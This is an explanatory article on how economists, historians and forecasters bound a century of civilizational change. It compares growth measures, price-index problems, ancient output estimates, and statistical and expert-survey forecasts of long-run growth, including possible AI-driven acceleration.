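# Methods for Bounding How Much a Civilization Can Change Within a Century

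## What a bound on a century of change is, and what to measure

A bound on a century of change is a reasoned limit on how much larger, richer or more capable a civilization could become in a hundred years, and on how far it could fall. Economists, historians, demographers, physicists and professional forecasters each study part of the problem, usually in different units, but they start from the same broad record. For most of history, the world's population and output hardly changed within a lifetime. Population and output per person both began to climb around 1800, and the world's yearly output has grown more than twentyfold over the past hundred years.

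Forecasts depend on how forecasters interpret that last century. A forecaster who takes it as the new normal expects growth by another factor of about twenty. One who sees it as a stage in a longer acceleration expects far more, and one who thinks the population boom was a one-off expects less. Each forecast is a growth factor, which is how many times larger a quantity is at the end of a period than at the start, so a town that goes from 1,000 people to 3,000 has a growth factor of 3. The quantity here is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, which was about $180 trillion in 2025 on the World Bank's figures.

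### Ceilings, speed limits and prediction intervals

People use the word "bound" for three different things, and a good deal of muddle comes from sliding between them.

A physical ceiling is a level that a civilization cannot pass, however clever it becomes, because of natural law or the energy and matter available to it. For example, people who stay on one planet cannot collect more sunlight than falls on it. Physical ceilings are the most reliable bounds, but they tend to be so far above present levels that they rule out only extravagant claims, and they do not indicate when a civilization might reach them.

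A speed limit caps how fast something can approach a level. For example, Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), reprinted by Equitable Growth, puts the growth of a human population with ample food at about 2.5 per cent a year, roughly a doubling every generation. Over a century, that rate would multiply today's 8.2 billion people by 12, to nearly 100 billion, which no demographer expects. The fastest growth on record for the whole world was 2.1 per cent, in 1968, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The limit holds only for people who raise children in the ordinary way, so it would not apply to a manufactured workforce. Speed limits usually fail in this way, when someone finds another process.

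A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Unlike the other two, it should sometimes miss. If a forecaster's 90 per cent intervals never miss, they are too wide. The test is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, but forecasters will not live to see the results of century-long forecasts. Intervals also depend on their makers' assumptions. Roodman fitted an equation to GWP since 10,000 BCE, ran it forward 10,000 times from 2019 and drew bands around the results. The bands account for the randomness of history and imprecision in the fitted numbers but not, as he notes, for doubt about whether the equation has the right form, which is probably the largest doubt in a hundred-year forecast.

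In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) allows that the economy may be nearing limits to growth "rates or levels", which are the first two kinds of bound. The two are separate, since an economy could be a trillionfold below its ceiling and still be unable to grow faster than 5 per cent a year. Only the third kind of bound, a judgement about probabilities, applies to decline, because nothing in physics stops a civilization from shrinking to nothing, and it can shrink much faster than it grew.

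### Compounding over a hundred years

If a quantity grows at a constant yearly rate *r*, it grows by a factor of (1 + *r*)^100 over a century. When growth is slow, its doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the yearly growth in per cent.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Doublings in 100 years | Growth factor over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 35 years | 2.9 | 7.2 |
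| 3% | 23 years | 4.3 | 19 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 14 | about 14,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 38 | about 250 billion |

At low growth rates, each extra percentage point of annual growth multiplies the size of the economy after a century by about 2.7. Someone unsure whether growth will average 1 or 3 per cent is therefore unsure about the size of the economy in 2126 by a factor of seven.

The bottom row needs to be read differently from the others. Economists who write about explosive growth usually mean GWP growing by more than 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a GWP of $180 trillion would grow within a century to more than five quadrillion dollars a year for each person now alive. Anyone who proposes such growth must therefore mean a burst followed by slower growth. Even a burst would matter, because twenty years at 30 per cent would multiply GWP by 190. If the economy then stood still for eighty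 years, growth over the century would still average 5.4 per cent a year.

Every row in the table describes exponential growth, in which the percentage rate and so the doubling time stay fixed. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose an economy takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, with the time continuing to halve. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 40 years, so the curve reaches infinity in year 40, a date called a finite-time singularity. No real economy can reach infinity, so the equation must stop describing the economy before then, but it doesn't show when. Roodman and Hanson disagree about which shape fits the past. Roodman treats the whole record as one long acceleration with random shocks, while Hanson prefers a few exponential eras, each much faster than the one before.

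It is hard to choose between steady and hyperbolic growth from a short stretch of data. Roodman estimates that the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which fits steady growth of 3.7 per cent a year and the early part of a hyperbolic curve equally well.

### Who uses such numbers

Climate economists use such bounds the most. Carbon dioxide released now does harm for centuries, so anyone pricing a tonne of it has to guess how rich people will be in 2100 and later. A bigger economy loses more when warming destroys a given share of output, but each lost dollar matters less to richer people. The standard treatment, which goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines these effects. If output per person grows by a factor *G* and population stays fixed, a loss of a given percentage of future output counts today in proportion to *G* to the power (1 − η), before any allowance for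 impatience. Here η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

With η at 1, the effects cancel and growth does not matter. With η at 1.5, a growth factor of 2.7 gives a weight of 0.61 and a growth factor of 19 gives 0.23, so moving from 1 per cent growth to 3 per cent cuts the present value of the same percentage loss by more than half. Damage counts most in futures where people stay poor, so the price depends mainly on the low end of the growth range, and a central estimate is not enough to set it.

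Researchers who study the long-term future care more about the high end. Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether the shape of past growth should influence what it funds, including work on AI safety. He concluded that the range of possible futures is wide and that a funder should try to shift the odds within it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, uses a century of progress as a unit of measurement and argues that AI could fit one into a decade. That claim cannot be tested until someone specifies what a century of progress contains.

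### The candidates

Population is the oldest measure, and Hanson notes that people regard it as relatively objective. Before about 1800 it was a fair proxy for technical ability, because better farming mostly fed more people rather than making each person richer. This is no longer true, because families have had fewer children as they have grown wealthier. A forecast of population alone would now miss most of what people mean by progress.

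Gross world product (GWP) reflects both population and output per person, so it is the usual choice for very long series. Roodman chose it over population because he thinks it better indicates a society's capacity to innovate. Output per person is a closer measure of how people live, but a world average combines two kinds of growth. Poor countries can grow fast by adopting existing knowledge, while frontier growth, the growth of output per person in the richest and most technically advanced economies, requires new knowledge. Roodman points out that China and other countries have raised global totals through catch-up growth, and that the room for such growth is limited.

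Energy use is measured in physical units, so comparing it across a century doesn't require historical prices. It is also the measure that connects most directly to a physical ceiling. But it measures inputs, not output, so when an engineer gets the same light from a tenth of the electricity, it shows no progress or even a decline.

Life expectancy measures something almost everyone wants, and no price index can distort it, but it cannot compound. The world average has nearly doubled in a century, and doubling it again, to about 140 years, would require a different kind of medicine.

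The historian Ian Morris built his social development index, set out in full in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), to compare East and West from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. He scores each region on energy capture per person, the size of its largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. Each trait is worth up to 250 points, with the maximum set by the highest level reached in 2000. The index covers things that GWP ignores, and Morris has projected it to 2100, but its results depend heavily on weighting the four traits equally. By his scoring the West rose from about 170 points in 1900 to about 906 in 2000, and roughly two-thirds of that rise came from war-making and information technology, which together had earned fewer than ten points in 1900. Giving those two traits half the weight would show much less change over the century from the same evidence.

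### What the price of light does to output statistics

GWP remains the most widely used of these measures, and its worst fault is the adjustment for inflation. Comparing output in two years requires removing changes in price, which is straightforward only while the goods stay the same. Tim Harford's BBC article *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of a journey from Lisbon to Luanda, which once took months by expedition, later took days by steamship, and now takes hours by plane. A historian tracking its price has to choose between following the ship's berth and switching to the airline ticket. If people gladly pay double to fly, it makes little sense to record that the price of the journey has doubled.

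The economist William Nordhaus found a way round this for one service, light, which can be measured in lumen-hours whether it comes from a log or a bulb. He burned 20 pounds of wood and measured the light with a meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp full of sesame oil. With such measurements and historical prices, he could work out what people had paid for light itself, rather than for candles or kerosene. Harford converts the results into hours of work. Sixty hours spent gathering and chopping wood produced the equivalent of 54 minutes of light from one modern bulb. By 1920 the same week's work bought more than five months of continuous light, and by the early 1990s, with compact fluorescent bulbs, it bought 52 years.

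Traditional price indexes caught very little of this. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996) compares a "true" price of light with a conventional index and finds that the conventional index overstated the rise in price, and so understated the growth in output, by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. Spread over two centuries, that is a factor of 30 to 40 per century, as large as or larger than the measured growth of the world economy over the past hundred years. Most of the improvement in lighting efficiency came after 1800. Nordhaus, in a passage reprinted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), puts the improvement at 0.04 per cent a year from Babylonian lamps to the candles of the early nineteenth century, and at 3.5 per cent a year from 1800 to 1992.

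The factor of 900 applies only to light, so it would be a mistake to multiply GWP by it. Households spend little on light, and productivity in some other services, such as haircuts, has grown far less since 1800. Nordhaus showed that the error in official figures can be enormous where technology has changed most, but he concluded only that those figures may significantly understate the growth of total output.

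De Long tried to find a figure that covers everything. He starts from growth models in which real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of kinds of goods on offer. He estimates that about three-quarters of world spending went on commodities that did not exist in 1800. If the old goods make up only a quarter, the range has grown fourfold, so he multiplies the rise in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four. De Long calls this step "somewhat arbitrary", and it is, but leaving it out amounts to choosing a factor of one, which is also hard to defend. He remarks that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his income but lose the right to buy anything invented after 1800, a loss that a standard index would not measure.

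### Why index numbers break at a regime shift

There is a problem even without new goods. Suppose, for example, that a country makes only bread and light. In the first year it produces 90 loaves at $1 each and 1 unit of light at $10. A century later it produces 180 loaves, still at $1 each, and 1,000 units of light at one cent each.

At the early prices, output grew from $100 to $10,180, a factor of 102. At the late prices, it grew from $90.01 to $190, a factor of 2.1. Both calculations are correct. Light was expensive at the early prices, so its thousandfold increase dominates the first result. At the late prices light is worth almost nothing, so the second result mostly reflects the change in bread. Statisticians often take the geometric mean of the two, here about 15, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't describe the preferences of anyone who lived in either year.

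This does little harm in ordinary times, because relative prices drift slowly, the two answers stay close, and a statistician can update the prices every year and chain the results together. During a regime shift, a lasting change from one typical growth rate to another, some prices collapse, others do not, and many goods appear that had no earlier price. The index is therefore least reliable when a forecaster most wants to use it. Angus Maddison built the series on which nearly all long-run work depends, and he valued past goods at recent prices, the method that gave 2.1 in the example.

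The choice of prices can change the date at which one country appears to have overtaken another, even for well-documented countries. Maddison's original estimates, in 1990 prices, had the United States overtaking Britain as the leading economy in the early twentieth century. Marianne Ward and John Devereux, using alternative price comparisons for 1870 to 1930, argued that the United States had already been ahead, and Our World in Data (2025) describes the correction as the most important one made to the pre-1940 series. Bolt and van Zanden, who maintain Maddison's database, still weigh the biases of three rival benchmarks in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2025). A forecast that "output will grow twentyfold by 2126" therefore needs at least a note on whose prices it uses, and adding a physical quantity or two is safer still.

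### How anyone knows the output of the ancient world

Many arguments about the next century rest on figures for gross world product (GWP) that go back thousands of years. No one kept accounts then, so scholars multiply an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person.

The income half rests on an argument from slow population growth. De Long notes that world population grew by about 0.07 per cent a year from 5000 BCE to 1345, while well-fed populations can grow by 2.5 per cent. Poverty probably held growth down, with most people living barely above subsistence. Skeletal evidence supports this. Preindustrial adult men averaged about 63 inches in height, compared with 69 inches for men today and for the hunter-gatherers who came before farming.

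De Long then quantifies the link. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. He uses this relation to estimate ancient incomes from population growth rates, cheerfully admitting that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air". Maddison instead assumed constant incomes near subsistence before 1500.

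Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion a year, from 4 million people at $400 each, Maddison's figure for subsistence. De Long's preferred series has about $0.37 billion for the same date, or some $92 a head. Nearly the whole gap comes from his adjustment for new goods, which he applies even to a time before those goods existed. Multiplying by four to undo it gives about $370 a head, close to Roodman's $400.

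The population half is weaker than it looks. The usual source is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, by the economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2021), reports that they admit to having almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and nothing to build on for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, but print figures for both. They also assign the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 to 35 per cent of countries. For dates before 1500, they often estimated population from how many people a place's kind of economy could feed, so an economist who uses their populations to measure ancient economies is partly measuring McEvedy and Jones's opinion of those economies.

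Guinnane found that McEvedy and Jones chose their world population total for the year 1 partly because it "fits better" on the exponentially rising curve that they believed everyone accepted. This matters for forecasts because a researcher who later fits a curve to their numbers will partly recover the curve they assumed.

The separate datasets also share a source, so they are not independent checks on one another. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, identifies only two estimates of long-run world output that come close to best practice, De Long's and Maddison's. Maddison relies heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. De Long takes his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer, who, Hanson notes, used McEvedy and Jones back to 10,000 BCE. Where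 Maddison had newer research, he sometimes revised the figures drastically, doubling Peru's population for the year 1000 and raising that of the future United States in 1500 by 125 per cent.

Errors in early population estimates matter very little for growth since 1900 but a great deal for claims about acceleration. De Long mentions one authority whose estimate for 5000 BCE is eight times everyone else's. If that were right, average population growth between then and 1345 would fall from 0.07 per cent a year to under 0.04, and the later speed-up would look much steeper. Century-by-century figures call for the same caution. In De Long's preferred series, world output shrinks by 14 per cent between 1200 and 1300, but that figure depends heavily on populations that nobody counted. Output then grows by a factor of 6.3 between 1800 and 1900, which depends heavily on his treatment of new goods.

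### The same hundred years on each measure

The past century is the best documented, so it is a fair test of the measures. In Kremer's series, world population was 1.8 billion in 1900 and 2.5 billion in 1950, and steady growth between those dates gives 2.1 billion for 1926. The World Bank's totals for 2025 imply 8.2 billion.

Measuring the change in output per person over a century requires joining series made by different people at different prices. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards with the growth rates in the Maddison data. Maddison's estimates, in 1990 dollars, are $1,526 for 1913, $2,113 for 1950 and $5,130 for 1989. Interpolating between the first two gives about $1,710 for 1926, so output per person roughly tripled by 1989. The World Bank figures show a further rise of 1.94 times from 1990 to 2025,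 for a total increase of about 5.8 times. Switching from Maddison to the World Bank in 2008 instead would give more than 6, so the choice of where to join the series changes the result by several per cent. GWP is then population times output per person.

De Long's series that includes new goods starts at $2.1 trillion in 1925, in 1990 dollars, and grows sixteenfold by 1995. World Bank growth figures extend it from there. The United States figures come from the Maddison Project, and the light figures come from Harford's BBC article. The energy figures come from Vaclav Smil's historical reconstruction, extended with the Energy Institute's yearly statistics. Life expectancy for 1926 lies between the historian James Riley's estimates for 1913 and 1950, and the recent figure is from the United Nations. Morris scores whole centuries, so his entry runs from 1900 to 2000. The energy, life expectancy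 and Morris figures are rounded.

| Measure | Start | End | Growth factor | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, world | about 39 years (1926) | about 73 years (now) | 1.9 | 0.6% |
| Population | 2.1 billion (1926) | 8.2 billion (2025) | 3.9 | 1.4% |
| Output per person, United States (2011 dollars) | $11,954 (1929) | $55,335 (2018) | 4.6 | 1.7% |
| Morris's index, West | about 170 (1900) | about 906 (2000) | 5.3 | 1.7% |
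| Output per person, world (2021 dollars) | $3,800 (1926) | $21,900 (2025) | 5.8 | 1.8% |
| Energy use | about 19,000 TWh (1926) | about 186,000 TWh (2024) | 10 | 2.4% |
| GWP, standard prices (2021 dollars) | $8 trillion (1926) | $180 trillion (2025) | 22 | 3.2% |
| GWP, De Long's new-goods version (2021 dollars) | $4.1 trillion (1925) | $180 trillion (2025) | 44 | 3.9% |
| Light bought by 60 hours' work | 5 months (1920) | 52 years (early 1990s) | about 120 | 6.9% |

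The answers range from 1.9 to about 120, and none is an arithmetical mistake. The two GWP rows differ by a factor of two, mostly because of De Long's adjustment, a fourfold correction that comes to a factor of 1.6 between 1925 and 1995 when spread evenly over two centuries. So people who disagree about whether the next century could bring a "hundredfold" change may well have different rows in mind.

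Output per person is the most useful measure for comparing ordinary forecasts, since growth economists work with it and its faults are familiar. GWP is better for claims about the scale of the whole economy or its distance from a physical ceiling. Neither shows much about which changes a century contained. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists developments between 1925 and 2025, including penicillin, the structure of DNA, digital computers, oral contraceptives, decolonisation and the atomic bomb. National accountants recorded the bomb at roughly what it cost the government to build, which does not reflect how much it changed the world.

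## Projecting steady growth, with a range

The simplest forecast of a century of growth extends the last century's average rate. At the past rate of 1.8 per cent a year, output per person would grow about sixfold by 2126. The range around that number is harder to estimate, and the most obvious method probably makes it too narrow.

Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, test that method among several others. It treats each year's growth as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The next century's average can then differ from the forecast because the coming years, or the past years that the forecaster averaged, may be lucky or unlucky. If σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, meaning the typical distance of a year from the average, then the error in forecasting average growth over the next *h* years from *T* years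 of data has a standard deviation of σ × √(1/*h* + 1/*T*).

In slides for the Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), climate economists put σ for the world at 2.7 percentage points in the twentieth century. With a hundred years of data and a hundred-year projection, the formula gives only 0.38 points, because good and bad years mostly cancel. An interval of one standard deviation either side of the average should contain the outcome 68 per cent of the time. For an average of 2 per cent, that interval is 1.6 to 2.4 per cent a year, which means growth by a factor of 5 to 11 over the century.

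In practice, periods of fast and slow growth last for decades. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, output per person grew by 1.2 per cent a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.0 per cent from 1931 to 1960, 2.9 per cent from 1961 to 1990 and 1.4 per cent from 1991 to 2017, according to Müller, Stock and Watson's *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (2019). If annual growth rates were independent, about two-thirds of thirty-year averages would lie within half a percentage point of the mean, and two of these four do not. Four observations are weak evidence, but they suggest that a forecaster should let the underlying growth rate drift over time.

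### From 113 countries to one interval

The econometricians Müller, Stock and Watson built their model with climate policy in mind. The first official US estimates of the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide relied on five growth scenarios that officials chose by judgement, without probabilities based on historical data.

The three start with output per person in every country that has at least 50 years of data and 3 million people. That gives 113 countries, home to 97 per cent of the world's population in 2017. The series run from 1900 to 2017, though fewer than half the countries have figures before 1950. They take logarithms, so that steady growth becomes a straight line, and fit each country's series with a smooth curve made of a straight line and fifteen slow waves. Keeping only the curve removes recessions and other swings shorter than about fifteen years, and reduces a full series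 of 118 yearly figures to 17 numbers that describe the long movements. Little useful information is lost, because a single business cycle is almost no help in forecasting output in 2117.

They then split each country's curve into two parts:

log output per person = world factor + country gap

The model ties the world factor to the average of the OECD countries from 1900 to 2017, so the factor represents frontier growth. The country gap is how far a country lies above or below that factor.

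The world factor grows each year at a rate *m*, plus noise, and *m* itself drifts:

*m* this year = (1 − ρ) × μ + ρ × *m* last year + a small shock

Here μ is the average growth rate over the very long run, and ρ, a number just under 1, sets how slowly the current rate returns to μ. With ρ at 0.993, a deviation has a half-life of 100 years, so if growth is one percentage point above μ today, the best guess for a century from now is still half a point above. Müller and colleagues assume a half-life between 50 and 150 years. The slow-return term, which the independent-draws formula lacks, accounts for much of the extra width in their forecast.

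Country gaps also drift, each moving very slowly towards a common level that the estimates put at a little over half the OECD average. The median half-life is 233 years, ranging from 70 for Liberia to 413 for the United States, so most poor countries would close only part of their gap within a century. Countries can also share shocks, which affects the world total because separate shocks in 113 countries largely cancel, while a shock that hits forty of them together does not. Müller and colleagues had a computer group countries that move together, without giving it any information about geography. The groups included ten European countries, the former Soviet bloc and two clusters in Asia.

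The model has more than 800 parameters, far more than the data alone can estimate precisely, so it is estimated with Bayesian methods. These start with a range of plausible values for each parameter, called the prior, and use the data to narrow it to the posterior. Each forecast run draws one set of values from the posterior and generates a path for every country over the next century. The run gives an average growth rate for the world, weighted by countries' 2017 populations, and the spread of these averages across many runs gives the prediction interval.

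The median growth rate of output per person is 2.0 per cent a year, with a 67 per cent interval of 1.1 to 3.0 per cent. Over a century, these rates would multiply output per person by about 7, with a range of about 3 to 19. That would raise today's world average of $21,900 to around $160,000 in the 2120s, with a range of $65,000 to $420,000. The outcome should fall outside this range about one time in three. These figures exclude population change, which would also affect GWP.

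The interval for average growth narrows over longer horizons. For a typical country it is 2.7 percentage points wide at 50 years and 2.2 at 100, because random variation between years cancels out more over the longer span. The range of outcomes still widens because the remaining uncertainty compounds for longer. For the world, that range is 1.7-fold to 4.4-fold growth after 50 years.

Pooling the countries also prevents some implausible results. When Müller and colleagues forecast each country from its own history alone, the median forecast put South Korea's output per person in a century at more than six times that of the United States, because South Korea grew so fast in the sample. In the pooled forecasts, a rich country's lead tends to shrink. Singapore's median growth forecast, for example, is only 1.4 per cent a year.

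### How well such intervals have done

To check their intervals, Müller and colleagues fitted the model to data up to 1977, forecast the following 20, 30 and 40 years, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They repeated this with data up to 1987 and 1997, forecasting over shorter spans. If the forecast probabilities are right, a quarter of countries should end up in the lowest quarter of their own forecast range.

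The 1977 forecasts were too optimistic, probably because they were made at the end of a long boom, shortly before debt crises stalled growth in much of Latin America and Africa. Measured against the world factor, 57 per cent of countries were in the lowest quarter of the forecast distribution after 20 years, and 46 per cent after 40. The later forecasts did reasonably well. For the 1987 forecasts, 30 per cent of countries were in the lowest quarter after 20 years. For the 1997 forecasts, only 12 per cent were, so those were slightly too pessimistic.

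A century-long forecast depends mainly on the world factor, but this check tests the country gaps much better. It includes only six forecasts of the world factor, and all six outcomes fell between the 20th and 41st percentiles of the forecast range. Because the forecasts share most of the same years, this doesn't prove bias, but it gives no reason to shift the range upwards. The longest span Müller and colleagues could check was 40 years.

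Lunsford and West ran a broader test on simpler methods, which forecast one series at a time and include some that Müller and Watson devised earlier. They used data from up to 23 mostly rich countries, with records from the late nineteenth century onwards. They took the first 48 years of each series, calculated a 68 per cent interval for the average of the next 10, 25 and 50 years, and noted whether the outcome fell inside. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process. With a perfectly calibrated method, 68 per cent of outcomes would fall inside the interval. The table gives the median over all countries and methods.

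| Variable | Countries | Caught at 10 years | Caught at 25 years | Caught at 50 years | Share of 50-year tests within ten points of 68% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person | 17 | 72% | 74% | 57% | 19% |
| Inflation | 17 | 75% | 65% | 58% | 12% |
| Growth of labour productivity | 23 | 75% | 67% | 69% | 17% |
| Long-term interest rates | 12 | 43% | 25% | 24% | 7% |
| Short-term interest rates | 8 | 43% | 27% | 29% | 8% |

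For growth and inflation, the median result is fairly close to 68 per cent. But the last column shows that at 50 years fewer than one test in five came within ten points of that figure, so the good medians reflect a mix of intervals that were much too narrow and others that were much too wide. Forecasts of interest rates failed badly at every horizon, which is a problem for climate economists because they need both growth and interest rates to value distant harm.

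The method that estimated the persistence of growth from the data did best on output per person. Its intervals contained the actual outcome a median of 64 per cent of the time over all three spans, against 61 per cent for the independent-draws rule. On this evidence, the simple rule is only a little too confident up to 50 years. The choice of period mattered more. When Lunsford and West used only data from 1919 onwards, the median for output per person rose to 85 per cent, because intervals based on data that included the Depression and the Second World War were wider than the calmer decades after 1967 required. Each country has only one non-overlapping 50-year span, so there is very little evidence on how a 100-year interval should perform.

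### What economists say when asked

Another way to get a range is to ask people who study growth. They can account for things missing from the data, although long-range judgement also has a mixed record.

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combined such a survey with a statistical forecast. The survey showed economists a chart of growth since 1900 and asked them for five percentiles of average growth in output per person between 2010 and 2100, for the world and its main regions. The median for the world was 2.1 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the distribution is roughly normal, about two-thirds of it lies between 1.0 and 3.2 per cent. Over a full century, those rates would multiply output per person by about 3 to 23, which nearly matches the interval from the 113 countries. The range was also wider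 than climate modellers had assumed. According to a university press release, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), the result implied a more than 35 per cent chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe standard scenario.

The agreement looks weaker in the individual answers. The Modeling Uncertainty Project slides show these at an interim stage, when 11 experts had replied. One expert's average forecast was 0.6 per cent a year and another's was 4.3 per cent, which compound over a century to factors of 1.8 and 67. The experts also differed widely in how sure they were. One had a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points, about half of what the independent-draws formula gives for a century, while the most uncertain had 2.16.

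Averaging the experts' percentiles gave a combined standard deviation of 1.15 points. That procedure averages how unsure each expert was and drops most of the disagreement between them. Picking an expert at random and drawing from that expert's distribution instead gives about 1.6 points. Either method is defensible, but a forecaster who treats the experts' disagreement as real uncertainty needs a wider range.

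A later survey by the research institute Resources for the Future, described in *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), dealt with overconfident experts by scoring them. In 2019 and 2020, ten economists, among them Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Charles Jones, gave ranges for future growth. Nine also gave ranges for 11 quantities in their field whose true values they did not know, and the researchers checked those ranges against the truth. Six of the nine passed a standard test of statistical accuracy, which about three-quarters of the experts in earlier studies of this kind had failed. The researchers weighted the six by accuracy and by how informative their ranges were, and ignored the other three. The combined 1st and 99th percentiles for average growth up to 2300 were −0.6 and 4.4 per cent a year. These are averages over nearly three centuries, and growth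 in a single century could easily be further from the middle.

Neither survey asked directly about AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey that did, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The main respondents were 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, and 38 superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments. All three groups forecast US growth and gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the fastest scenario, AI systems surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks.

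The economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance. Their median forecast for US growth in 2045–49 was 2.5 per cent a year overall, and 3.5 per cent if the fast scenario came true. Superforecasters forecast 4.0 per cent in that scenario and the AI specialists 5.3 per cent, and Karger and colleagues sum up the experts' view as growth of around 4 per cent. The US economy grew at almost exactly that pace from 1951 to 1973, when its population was growing faster. The economists mostly explained their caution by slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise measured productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, ageing and trade wars.

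These forecasts cover one country's total output, and only until 2050, so they can't be compared directly with a century of world output per person, but they do give a sense of scale. If fast AI progress raised world growth by one percentage point for a hundred years, the median of Müller and colleagues would rise from 2 to 3 per cent and the growth factor from 7 to 19, the top of their 67 per cent interval.

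Even within the fast scenario, the median economist was very uncertain, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.0 and 7.0 per cent. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. A weakness of their sample is that only 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted took part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, although correcting for this changed the growth forecasts only modestly.

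### Why the intervals assume no regime shift

The statistical intervals hold only if the next century belongs to the same growth mode as the last. The data begin in 1900, when industrial growth was well under way in the rich countries that define the world factor. They cover two world wars and a depression, but no change on the scale of the move from farming to industry. A forecaster in 1750 who fitted the same equations to the previous two centuries would have found slow growth with small variations and projected more of it.

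The drift in the growth rate allows growth to rise and stay high, but it can't be relied on to cover this possibility because its size depends on one parameter, the long-run standard deviation of *m*, which the data barely inform. If swings in the growth rate take about a century to fade by half, 118 years of data contain roughly one swing, which is too few to measure their typical size. Müller and colleagues set a prior for this parameter centred on 1.05 percentage points. After they added the data from 113 countries, the median estimate was 1.13, with nearly the same spread.

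So the width of the forecast partly reflects a judgement. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this and show how their forecast of world growth changes when they change the prior.

| Prior for the drift | Low end (17th percentile) | Median | High end (84th percentile) | Growth factors over a century, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual size | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 4 to 17 |
| Their choice | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3 to 19 |
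| One and a half times the usual size | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 2 to 21 |

A larger drift moves the low end of the range most. Growth in the OECD slowed over the last 25 years of the data, and the model then projects more of that slowdown to continue.

No row comes near explosive growth. The prior caps the standard deviation at 2 points, and even at that cap a growth rate of 30 per cent would lie about 14 standard deviations from the average. The model therefore gives such growth a probability of practically zero, but this result comes from the prior and the bell-shaped distributions its builders chose, not from any observation, so citing the interval as evidence against an AI-driven takeoff would be circular. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), concludes that economic considerations give no good reason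 to dismiss such growth this century. Some growth models do produce it when machines replace people in both production and research.

Rennert and colleagues made the same assumption explicitly. They used Müller and colleagues' projections to price carbon, but found some of the extreme paths implausible and consulted Stock about trimming them. For each span of years, they looked up the fastest and slowest growth that any country had sustained. Over 50 years, the records are 7.0 per cent a year, in Equatorial Guinea from 1958 to 2008, and −2.4 per cent, in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1954 to 2004. Over a hundred years, no country in the data has averaged more than 3 per cent or less than −1 per cent. They compared these records with the extremes from their expert survey and kept whichever limit was looser. For fast growth over a century, that limit is 5.1 per cent a year, and they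 lowered any path above it to the limit.

The 3 per cent record also helps in judging the ordinary interval. Müller and colleagues give the world about a one-in-six chance of growing faster over the next century than any single country has over a hundred years. That upper tail is generous if the world keeps its present growth mode, so the main doubt about the high end is whether the world will stay in that mode.

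### How low steady growth could go

Growth can also fade without a catastrophe. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, one of the ten economists in the Resources for the Future survey, described the best-known way this could happen. In the long run, output per person at the frontier rises because people find new ideas, and a shrinking population has fewer people to find them.

In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of people. Suppose population falls by 1 per cent a year. This is roughly what happens if women average 1.5 children each, since each generation is then nearly 30 per cent smaller than the last. Growth in output per person starts at 2 per cent a year and falls in step with population. Total future growth is then 0.02/0.01 = 2 in logarithms, so output per person can rise by a factor of at most e², or 7.4. It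 rises by a factor of 3.5 in the first hundred years and eventually levels off as the population heads towards zero.

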